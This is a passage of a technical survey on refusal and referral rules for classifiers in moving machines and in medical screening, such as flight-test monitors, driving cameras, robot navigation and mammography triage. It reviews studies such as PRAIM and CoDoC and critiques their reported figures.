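Refusing a prediction in a moving machine means taking a different action, such as a pilot breaking off a manoeuvre, a car braking or a robot taking another route. A few research groups have tested refusal rules for such machines, nearly always in simulation or on recorded images.

### Warning a test pilot

Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is still uncertain, and they need a clear signal to break off before the aircraft exceeds a limit. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed such a signal and tested it only in simulation, without a pilot.

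The simulated manoeuvre was a rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The team used a simple aircraft model from members of the US Air Force's test pilot school and drew its parameters at random from a known range for each run. A run became unsafe when sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g.

At each moment, the monitor does the following:

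1. It takes the last three readings of six quantities, including sideslip angle, roll rate and sideways acceleration, and predicts all six for 0.25 seconds later. The predictor is a linear formula that the team fitted to safe runs.
2. It measures how close this predicted state is to past unsafe and safe ones. The unsafe examples are the predictions that the same formula makes from readings taken 0.25 seconds before each recorded failure.
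3. It subtracts the squared distance to the nearest safe example from the squared distance to the nearest unsafe one, as in the rule that Feldman and colleagues developed earlier for drones, and raises an alarm if the result is at or below a cutoff.

The designer sets the cutoff by ranking the scores of 50 unsafe runs, as in the drone rule. For a miss rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 46th-lowest score. With 50 runs, the lowest miss rate available is about 2%.

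The pilot can also watch a number that rises as the state looks more dangerous, and break off the manoeuvre when it reaches the chosen miss rate. If 20 of the 50 past unsafe states looked at least as safe as the current one, the number is 21/51, or 41%. Feldman and colleagues call it a measure of risk, but it isn't the chance that the manoeuvre will go wrong. A pilot would have to learn that if unsafe runs are rare, the chance of failure can be much lower than 41% at that reading.

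The team fitted the monitor to ten different sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 runs. They counted a miss when the monitor had not raised an alarm in an unsafe run by 0.25 seconds before the failure. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. The monitor raised fewer false alarms in safe runs than versions that omitted the prediction step or replaced it with a standard compression method. The results are curves without printed values, so readers can rank the methods but can't get exact rates.

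One simpler rule did better, predicting the sideways acceleration and raising an alarm when the prediction came too close to 0.5 g. A designer who knows the limit as a number therefore doesn't need a library of past failures. Feldman and colleagues intend their method for limits that nobody can compute in flight, such as those that need a structural analysis or a pilot's judgement, but they haven't tested it on such a limit yet.

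The 0.25 seconds of warning was chosen in advance rather than measured. People need about that long to react to a light or a sound, so a pilot would barely have begun to move the controls. A longer warning requires predicting further ahead, which will usually be less accurate and cause more false alarms. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft is a typical draw from the simulated range of parameters, but engineers run test flights partly because they aren't sure of those parameters.

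### A monitor for a driving camera

Salvi and colleagues used recorded images from a public dataset for their driving-camera monitor, described in the first section. The monitor assesses the conditions in which each image was taken, such as weather, type of street, time of day, brightness and contrast. It sorts these conditions into groups to which an image can partly belong, and learns whether the object detector is reliable in each group.

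Training produced ten groups, and the detector was unreliable in two of them. One was clear nights on city streets with poor visibility. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the conditions in which the car may drive itself, then tested several monitors on the remaining images, which numbered about 2,300.

In the first test, a monitor had to flag every image in which the detector missed an object. The percentages below are calculated from the published safety gains, residual hazards and availability costs.

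| Monitor | Flagged among images with a missed object | Flagged among other images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 39% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 35% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 2% |

A useful monitor flags a much larger share in the first column than in the second. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the naive Bayes classifier and the decision tree improved safety about as much as a random monitor. The neural network was also no better than chance, and the fuzzy monitor rarely raised an alarm.

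Something is wrong with these figures, though. A random monitor should flag both kinds of image equally often, and a gap of 12 points is too large to be chance with this many images. Since the detector is the same, safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. Perhaps the monitors weren't all scored on the same images.

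The second test, whose main results appear in the first section, counted only hazardous misses of a stopped car. The fuzzy monitor caught none of these, and the random monitor caught about four in ten but reduced availability by 43%.

### Safe settings for a group of robots

A classifier can also judge a machine's settings before the machine starts to move. In 2024, Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues, in *Ensuring Safe Social Navigation via Explainable Probabilistic and Conformal Safety Regions*, applied the method from the platooning simulation to 20 small wheeled robots that cross paths on their way between four targets. They simulated 10,000 runs of five minutes each and varied three settings:

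- the safety margin around each robot, from 0 to 10 cm;
- the time a robot allows itself for stopping, from 0 to 1 second, where a longer time makes it slower near obstacles;
- the relaxation time, from 0 to 1 second, where a shorter time makes it change its velocity faster.

A run counted as safe if no robots collided. With ε at 10%, the safety region accepted 84% of the collision-free runs and 7% of those with collisions. The same SVM without a calibrated threshold accepted 89% and 18%.

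Narteni and colleagues compare the 7% with the 10% limit, but the theorem's limit applies to the share of all runs that are both accepted and unsafe. Their accuracy figures imply that a little under half of the runs had collisions, so the ordinary SVM wrongly accepted about 8% of all runs, already within the limit. The region was stricter only because the algorithm's target is half of ε.

A cubic formula in which three settings interact is hard for an engineer to read, so Narteni and colleagues also looked for simple rules that approximate the region. The best combination accepted a run if the safety margin was above 7 cm or the relaxation time was at most 0.25 seconds. It accepted 70% of the collision-free runs and 21% of those with collisions, so it did worse on both counts than the SVM without any threshold. A worst-case calculation from the robots' speed and reaction times gives a safety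 margin of 14 to 38 cm, depending on the relaxation time. This margin rules out collisions if the robots' sensing is perfect.

Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions*, repeated the simulation but classified each run by how evenly the robots spread out. At each moment, they connected robots within a gradually increasing distance of each other and recorded the distance at which each separate group joined another. They divided each distance by the total to get shares p_i and computed the entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is highest when all the distances are equal and falls when the robots bunch together. Runs with low average entropy tended to have collisions, while those with high average entropy tended to have deadlocks, in which robots block each other and none can move. Averages between 2.68 and 2.75 were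 associated with neither.

Toscano-Duran and colleagues report that entropy did better than the settings on every measure, but their own table contradicts this. At ε = 10%, 12% of the runs with collisions fell inside the entropy region and 10% fell inside the region based on settings. With the conformal method, the figures were 17% and 10%. Their SVM for the settings was also less accurate than the original one, at 78% instead of 86%. Because a run's average entropy can't be computed until the run is over, the rule can sort finished simulations but can't stop a robot during a run. They leave working out safe settings from entropy for future work.

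### A classifier inside the controller

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, built a calibrated classifier into a robot's planner so the planner rejects dangerous routes before the robot moves. Their system compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and learns how each action changes them. A small neural network then gives every predicted state a safety score. The researchers set the cutoff so that at most a fraction δ of held-out images that violate the safety constraint score above it.

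The planner also allows for its own prediction errors. It uses calibration data to bound the error at each step, works out how errors could build up over the plan, and accepts the plan only if every state the robot might reach scores above the cutoff. A further constraint, a form of novelty refusal, keeps the plan among states that resemble the training data.

The table shows the share of simulated runs that obeyed the constraint. Each figure comes from about 35 runs.

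| Task and constraint | Full method | Without the allowance for errors | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, limit on one angle | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Arm moving a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Two arms moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 54% |

On the cube task, a good classifier was not enough, because the planner applied it to states the robot didn't actually reach. The allowance for errors accounted for most of the improvement. It somewhat reduced performance on the rope task, where the full method reached the goal in 89% of runs and the unconstrained planner in all of them. Even 35 runs without a violation only show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 8%.

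The team tested a real pair of robot arms with a rope, but only with the planner that has no safety constraints. The full method took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds to compute each step, while the training images were 0.02 to 0.05 seconds apart. That is too slow for a fast-moving robot, though a simulation can be paused during each computation.

The theorem behind the method covers errors in predicting the next state but not the safety classifier's errors, so the chance of staying safe may be lower than the stated level. A planner is also likely to find the classifier's mistakes, because it searches for routes the classifier labels safe, and the calibration images didn't come from such a search. Feldman and colleagues' drone planner had a similar problem when it steered around an alarm zone.

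### Errors over a whole journey

Salvi and colleagues estimate how often their detector misses a stopped car. They assume one such car every 500 metres, a speed of 40 km/h and ten images a second. When an object is present, the detector misses it in 23% of images, even in the permitted conditions. It therefore misses a stopped car in about 0.05% of all images, or roughly once every three minutes. They count every miss as a crash, which is very cautious because, with their tracker and brakes, a crash takes 14 misses in a row.

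The risk a journey adds depends on whether errors come singly or in bursts. Suppose a car makes ten predictions a second for an hour, 36,000 in total, and one prediction in 100,000 is both accepted and wrong. The expected number of errors is 0.36 whether every prediction is independent or errors come only in bursts of 100, for example because low sun blinds the camera for ten seconds.

| | At least one error in the hour | At least 14 errors in a row |
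|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 30% | practically 0% |
| Bursts of 100 | 0.36% | 0.36% |

Bursts of errors are better than scattered errors if a single error can cause a crash, because they fall on fewer journeys. They are far worse if a crash takes 14 errors in a row, because the tracker doesn't protect against them. Real driving is closer to the second case, since neighbouring images show nearly the same scene. Testers can't tell which case applies from an error rate on shuffled images, so they need recordings of whole drives.

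The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the error probabilities of all the steps, however the errors depend on each other. Nath and colleagues use this bound for prediction errors by dividing the allowed failure probability δ by the number of steps in the plan. For a plan of 15 steps and a δ of 10%, each step may fail with a probability of 0.67%, and the calibration set needs at least 149 examples. For the hour's drive with a δ of 1%, the calibration set would need about 3.6 million examples. Their planner also makes a new plan at every step, so the guarantee for one plan doesn't cover the whole task.

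The flight-test monitor avoids the problem by treating a whole manoeuvre as one example, so its miss rate applies to the manoeuvre, however many predictions the monitor makes during it. But this doesn't help a pilot who repeats the same manoeuvre in the same aircraft. In the simulation, the aircraft's parameters fully determine what happens, so the monitor would miss the danger either on every repeat or on none.

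Several components can also fail together, as when fog affects more than one sensor. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that an average error rate for the perception component is enough only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, designers need a guarantee for the current input.

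If the fuzzy monitor's 3% rate of needless alarms held over a continuous drive, a car processing ten images a second would raise about 19 needless alarms a minute. They would probably come in clusters, but no driver would accept a request to take over for each one.

### When refusing is itself dangerous

Bensalem and colleagues observe that a monitor that rejects every input makes a neural network safe but useless. Such a monitor doesn't make a fast-moving vehicle safe, because the vehicle then has to act without the network's information.

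When a car's camera system refuses a prediction, returning control to the driver is the slowest option. If the driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) travels 150 metres in that time. Handing over control therefore suits a refusal that the system can predict, such as one caused by fog further along the road, but not a sudden one.

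An emergency stop from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² takes about 56 metres, so it handles an obstacle much better, but it puts the car at risk of being hit from behind. A driver who follows 30 metres behind and needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking, so the cars collide if both brake equally hard. A needless stop in dense traffic can therefore cause the kind of crash the monitor is meant to prevent.

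Slowing down gently is usually the best first response, as it gives more time and leaves the other two options open. Braking at 1 m/s² for five seconds reduces a car's speed from 30 to 25 metres per second and its braking distance by 31%. But the car still has to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles while it slows, so slowing down doesn't solve the problem if the car relied only on the refused prediction to do this. Aircraft have fewer options, since an aeroplane can't stop in flight, and breaking off a manoeuvre also takes control movements.

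Caution can also bring a group of machines to a halt. Toscano-Duran and colleagues found hardly any deadlocks with safety margins of up to 10 cm, and had to allow margins of up to 50 cm to produce enough deadlocks to study. A deadlock among small robots in an empty hall only wastes time, but one during an evacuation could block a corridor.

Under Chow's rule, the right threshold for refusal therefore depends on how much harm a refusal could do in each situation. Suppose a wrong prediction leads to a crash one time in ten. If an emergency stop on a busy motorway leads to an equally bad crash one time in 1,000, the car should stop only when the chance of an error is above 1%. In an empty car park, where a stop might cause a crash one time in 100,000, it should stop when the chance of an error is above 0.01%. None of the studies above adjusts its threshold in this way.

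Bensalem and colleagues suggest combining monitors on single components with monitors on the whole system. The system can then ignore a wrong label that doesn't affect the control decision, and switch from the advanced controller to a basic one if the label does affect it. This would avoid many needless interventions, as long as the basic controller works under the conditions that caused the refusal.

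### What standards ask for

Standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for cars deal mainly with malfunctions, but a classifier that mislabels a pedestrian may be working as designed. Bensalem and colleagues point to ISO 21448, which covers hazards from limited performance or an incomplete specification. In their view, the guidelines and standards available in 2023 gave only high-level principles and left concrete methods open to interpretation.

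ISO 34503 is a standard for describing the conditions in which an automated car may operate. According to Salvi and colleagues, its default mode requires a monitor that detects when the car leaves those conditions. They listed their permitted and excluded conditions in the standard's format, but assumed that such a monitor existed and didn't build one.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper gives guidance for two levels of application and defines Level 1 as those that enhance human capabilities. The main topics for Level 1 include assurance of the learning process, explainability and an ethics-based assessment. The trade publication AIN (2024) reported that the agency wants people to stay involved and oversee these systems. A monitor that warns a test pilot and leaves the decision to the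 pilot seems to fit Level 1.

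## Clinical studies of classifiers that refer uncertain cases

Most of the evidence on classifiers that refer refused cases to people comes from medical screening. One reason is that a mammogram can wait until a radiologist has time to read it, whereas a self-driving car has seconds at most to replace a refused prediction. Another is that breast cancer screening already employs radiologists, so they can read a refused exam as they would in ordinary practice.

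In Germany's programme, two radiologists read each exam independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to call the woman back for more tests (a recall). About six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images.

### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a scheme called decision referral, in which a classifier handles the clear exams and a radiologist handles the rest. If the safety score h(x) is high for clearly normal exams (the developers use the opposite sign), the scheme has two thresholds:

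- above the upper threshold, the classifier labels the exam normal;
- below the lower threshold, it labels the exam suspicious;
- between the two, it gives no prediction and the radiologist decides.

In the main version, the researchers set the upper threshold so that 3% of cancers in held-out data scored above it, and the lower threshold so that 2% of cancer-free exams scored below it. Each threshold controls a different error, which matters because a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm.

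When the software labels an exam suspicious, the radiologist first reads the exam without help. The software shows a warning, called the safety net, only if the radiologist finds nothing. This order keeps the label from influencing the first reading, and the label doesn't lead directly to a recall.

Leibig and colleagues tested the scheme on past exams. The table gives results for two screening sites that were not involved in developing the classifier, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of cancer-free exams judged normal.

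| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly labelled normal without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Classifier alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, more automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, less automation | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The classifier alone did worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the main version of decision referral did better on both. The classifier was more accurate than the radiologists on the exams where it was confident, and the radiologists handled the rest. For a single reader, the gain is about ten fewer false alarms per 1,000 women and one more cancer found per 6,400 women.

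These results come from a simulation in which Leibig and colleagues assumed that the radiologist would accept every normal label and every warning. For uncertain exams, they used the decisions that radiologists had made at the time, without any software. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so a cancer that both readers missed couldn't count against any method. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study.

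### The PRAIM study

The PRAIM study tested Vara's software in routine screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, analysed data from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged 56.7% of the exams as normal and 1.5% as suspicious, and made no prediction for the other 42%. Radiologists read every exam, so the software never made the final decision.

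The 119 radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the viewer that displayed the software's predictions. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used that viewer (260,739 women) and to the control group otherwise (201,079 women). The adjusted figures correct for differences between the groups.

| | AI group, raw | Control, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
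|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjusted increase in cancers found is 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The difference in recalls could be due to chance.

Most of the gain probably came from the safety net. It showed 2,233 warnings, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. Of the women whose warnings were accepted, 204 had cancer, which is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The total adjusted gain was 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have caught some of them.

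More than half of the adjusted gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never become invasive, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

The normal tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal in the AI group, and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had 36. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams with a normal tag, compared with 30 seconds on exams without a prediction, so they may have looked less carefully at the tagged exams. But chance alone would produce a difference in cancers this large about one time in 15, and some radiologists may have switched to the other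 viewer when they saw something suspicious. Even if the tags made radiologists miss 16 cancers, the safety net found many more.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading to do, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found than the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found in those exams, but it can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which will appear only in follow-up data.

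#### What the choice of viewer leaves open

The normal tag was already visible in the list of waiting exams. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read all the exams tagged normal and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. The control group therefore had a larger share of difficult exams. The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

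The researchers estimated each exam's probability of being in the AI group from which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. They then weighted each exam by its probability of being in the other group, which emphasizes the kinds of exams that were about equally likely to be in either. If two radiologists used the AI viewer for 90% of their normal-tagged exams, each of those exams in the AI group gets a weight of 0.1 and each one in the control group gets 0.9. After weighting, the two groups match on radiologists and normal tags.

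The recall result depends heavily on this adjustment. The raw recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group, but the adjusted rate is 2.5% lower. The detection result depends less on it, since the AI group found more cancers before and after adjustment, and also adjusting for age and breast density made no difference.

The adjustment can't correct for anything a radiologist noticed on the images before choosing a viewer. If radiologists tended to switch to their usual viewer for worrying exams, the control group received extra cancers and recalls. The true gain in detection would then be larger than reported, but the recall rate in the AI group would look better than it should. Eisemann and colleagues also ran their analysis with a placebo in place of the software and found a difference of 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%). They take this to show that no bias remained, but a bias of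 more than half the size of the reported gain is still possible.

PRAIM also doesn't show whether withholding the uncertain predictions helped. Testing this would require a third group of radiologists who saw a prediction for every exam.

#### A randomised trial and a threshold that had to move

The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women to the two groups at random, which avoided self-selection. Its software assigned each exam to one or two radiologists, so a person read every exam in this trial too. Eisemann and colleagues cite its earlier results, a 20% higher detection rate and an increase in recalls from 2.0% to 2.2%.

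*AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screening rounds. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 and 93 cancers. This measure, which PRAIM hasn't yet reported, includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. The trial supports the claim that triage doesn't make screening noticeably worse, but the difference is too small to show that it makes screening better. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers.

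Thresholds don't always carry over to a new setting. Vara's developers had calibrated theirs on past German exams to tag 60% as normal and 1.5% as suspicious, and the rates in PRAIM were close to that. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold for Google's mammography software when they ran it at 12 British sites, because the new data differed enough from the earlier data. The software processed 9,266 cases there without affecting anyone's care.

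### Learning when the clinician does better

Decision referral sends radiologists the exams on which the classifier is least confident, but radiologists may make more errors on those exams than the classifier does. Suppose a classifier and a clinician have the following error rates.

| Distance from the decision boundary | Share of cases | Classifier's error rate | Clinician's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
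| Near | 10% | 30% | 35% |
| Medium | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Far | 70% | 1% | 2% |

Each has an overall error rate of 5.7%. A fixed band around the boundary would refer the near cases and raise the error rate to 6.2%. Referring only the medium cases would lower it from 5.7% to 4.5%.

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, is designed to determine when a classifier should defer to a clinician. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) gave it the classifier's score z, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. CoDoC doesn't need the image or access to the classifier's internals, so a hospital can add it to commercial software.

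The designer chooses a weight λ for sensitivity, which leaves 1 − λ for specificity. If the classifier predicts disease, referring the case helps when the patient is healthy and the clinician recognises this, and does harm when the patient is ill and the clinician misses it. CoDoC therefore refers cases with score z if

(1 − λ) · f(z, clinician right | healthy) > λ · f(z, clinician wrong | ill),

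where f(z, clinician right | healthy) is how often a healthy patient has score z and gets a correct opinion from the clinician. If the classifier predicts no disease, the condition becomes

λ · f(z, clinician right | ill) > (1 − λ) · f(z, clinician wrong | healthy).

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal, but here the penalty depends on how accurate clinicians are at each classifier score. The range of scores referred to clinicians can therefore extend further on one side of the decision boundary than the other, or lie away from the boundary.

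With few past cases, many different thresholds fit the data equally well, and most of them will do worse on new patients. CoDoC first smooths the four frequencies in the formulas, which usually leaves a single best zone. This did better on the smallest mammography dataset than searching for thresholds directly, the method Leibig and colleagues had used, but made almost no difference on the large datasets.

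#### Results on past cases

The British test set contained 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. These cancers include some that the original readers missed, so the sensitivities are lower than in the German data.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
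| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Two readers and arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When CoDoC could refer cases to two readers, it cut the average number of readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The version tuned for specificity reduced false alarms from 39 to 31 per 1,000 healthy women, or by about 20%, although the abstract gives 25%.

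Dvijotham and colleagues also claim that CoDoC with a single reader, who sees only 15% of the exams, is more accurate than two readers. It had fewer false alarms but missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers, which lowered sensitivity by 3.2 points. They allow a margin of five points before they call one method's sensitivity worse than another's, which seems generous when each point represents about four missed cancers.

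In an American dataset, CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and halved the number of readings. That test set had about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would lower the sensitivity by more than three points.

The tuberculosis results are the most informative about when referral can help. Five commercial classifiers and three radiologists had judged chest X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC improved the specificity of the three weaker classifiers by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a significant loss of sensitivity, but it didn't improve the two best.

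To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test answers and use up to ten referral zones. It still gained almost nothing for those two classifiers. Their scores did not usefully indicate when a radiologist would do better, so no referral rule based on the score could have helped. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it introduces referral.

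All of these results combine past opinions from clinicians who didn't know a classifier would be involved. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as "hypothetical", and there seems to be no published trial of CoDoC with new patients. Other researchers have taken up the idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a model that assigns each scan to a classifier or a radiologist, who then judges the stage of liver scarring. The model reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%, but this result also comes from test sets.

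### How people respond to a referral

Simulations like these assume that people judge a referred case just as they would have without the software. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of which show no animals. A classifier separated the empty photographs from those with animals and referred the 1% on which it was least reliable compared with people.

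Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 referred images, divided among four conditions. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred. Based on the published averages, accuracy was about 56% when they saw only the model's prediction and about 59% when they saw both the prediction and the deferral message. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult, but they didn't measure this.

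Predictions did harm because people followed them most when they were unsure themselves. People who saw only the model's prediction were right 41.9% of the time on images the model misclassified, which is worse than guessing. For a referred case, it therefore seems better to say that the model has deferred without showing its prediction. But the researchers chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half of them, and they don't expect the result to hold for every task or level of expertise.

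#### When only part of the prediction is missing

A referral message had a less desirable effect on clinicians in a study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The researchers gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. The classifier predicted each cause separately, so it could withhold one prediction and show the other two.

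Each clinician treated three patients without software and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see every prediction and the others to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. They used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of the total withheld, to make the system less perfect. The table covers only the conditions for which the system had marked its prediction as potentially harmful.

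| | No software | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but not given it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments they would have caused. But clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without software. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, or that the two causes on display may have come to mind more easily than the third. All the clinicians in this group had ticked a box confirming that the message did not indicate whether the condition was present or absent.

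The comparison with no software is less reliable because the patients assessed without it always came first, so tiredness or boredom could have made later decisions worse in both groups. The randomised comparison is between the last two columns, where withholding predictions reduced unnecessary treatment and left undertreatment about the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence for withholding a wrong prediction rather than showing it, but weaker evidence that the message itself causes undertreatment. It was also an online survey with no real patients.

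Experience with such software may limit the rise in undertreatment, which was 13 points among clinicians who had never used it in practice and only 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

### Adding the person's errors to the classifier's

Suppose a classifier accepts 70% of cases with an error rate of 1% and refers the other 30% to people who get 10% of them wrong. The combined error rate is

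0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% = 0.7% + 3.0% = 3.7%.

People make four-fifths of these errors. Halving the classifier's error rate would lower the overall error rate only to 3.35%, while reducing the human error rate from 10% to 8% would lower it to 3.1%.

Designers often know how accurate people are on average but not on the referred cases. If the same people would get 1.5% of the accepted cases wrong, their error rate over all cases is about 4%. A designer who used 4% for the referred cases would predict a combined error rate of 1.9%, about half the true figure.

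Referred cases are often harder for people too, because the same things confuse people and classifiers. A distant animal occupies few pixels, and dense breast tissue can hide a tumour from both radiologists and software. Participants in Bondi and colleagues' study who saw no prediction were right on 66.3% of the images that the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified. The volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti images were right about 96% of the time on a much more typical mix of images. They were also different people, so the difficulty of the referred images explains only part of that gap.

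In the example, people working alone make errors on 4% of cases and the combined system makes errors on 3.7%, so the main benefit is the 70% reduction in people's work. If the referral message or the loss of easy cases raised their error rate on referred cases from 10% to just over 11%, the gain in accuracy would disappear. To get a realistic figure, a designer has to measure people's accuracy on referred cases while they use the system.

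Screening also requires a separate calculation for people with the disease. With six cancers per 1,000 women, a system could miss every cancer and still have an overall error rate well below 3.7%. Suppose that, among women with cancer, the classifier labels 3% normal, correctly flags 57% and refers 40%. The system then misses 11% of all cancers (3% + 8%) if radiologists miss a fifth of the referred cases, and 15% (3% + 12%) if they miss three in ten. In Leibig and colleagues' external data, a single radiologist missed 13%.
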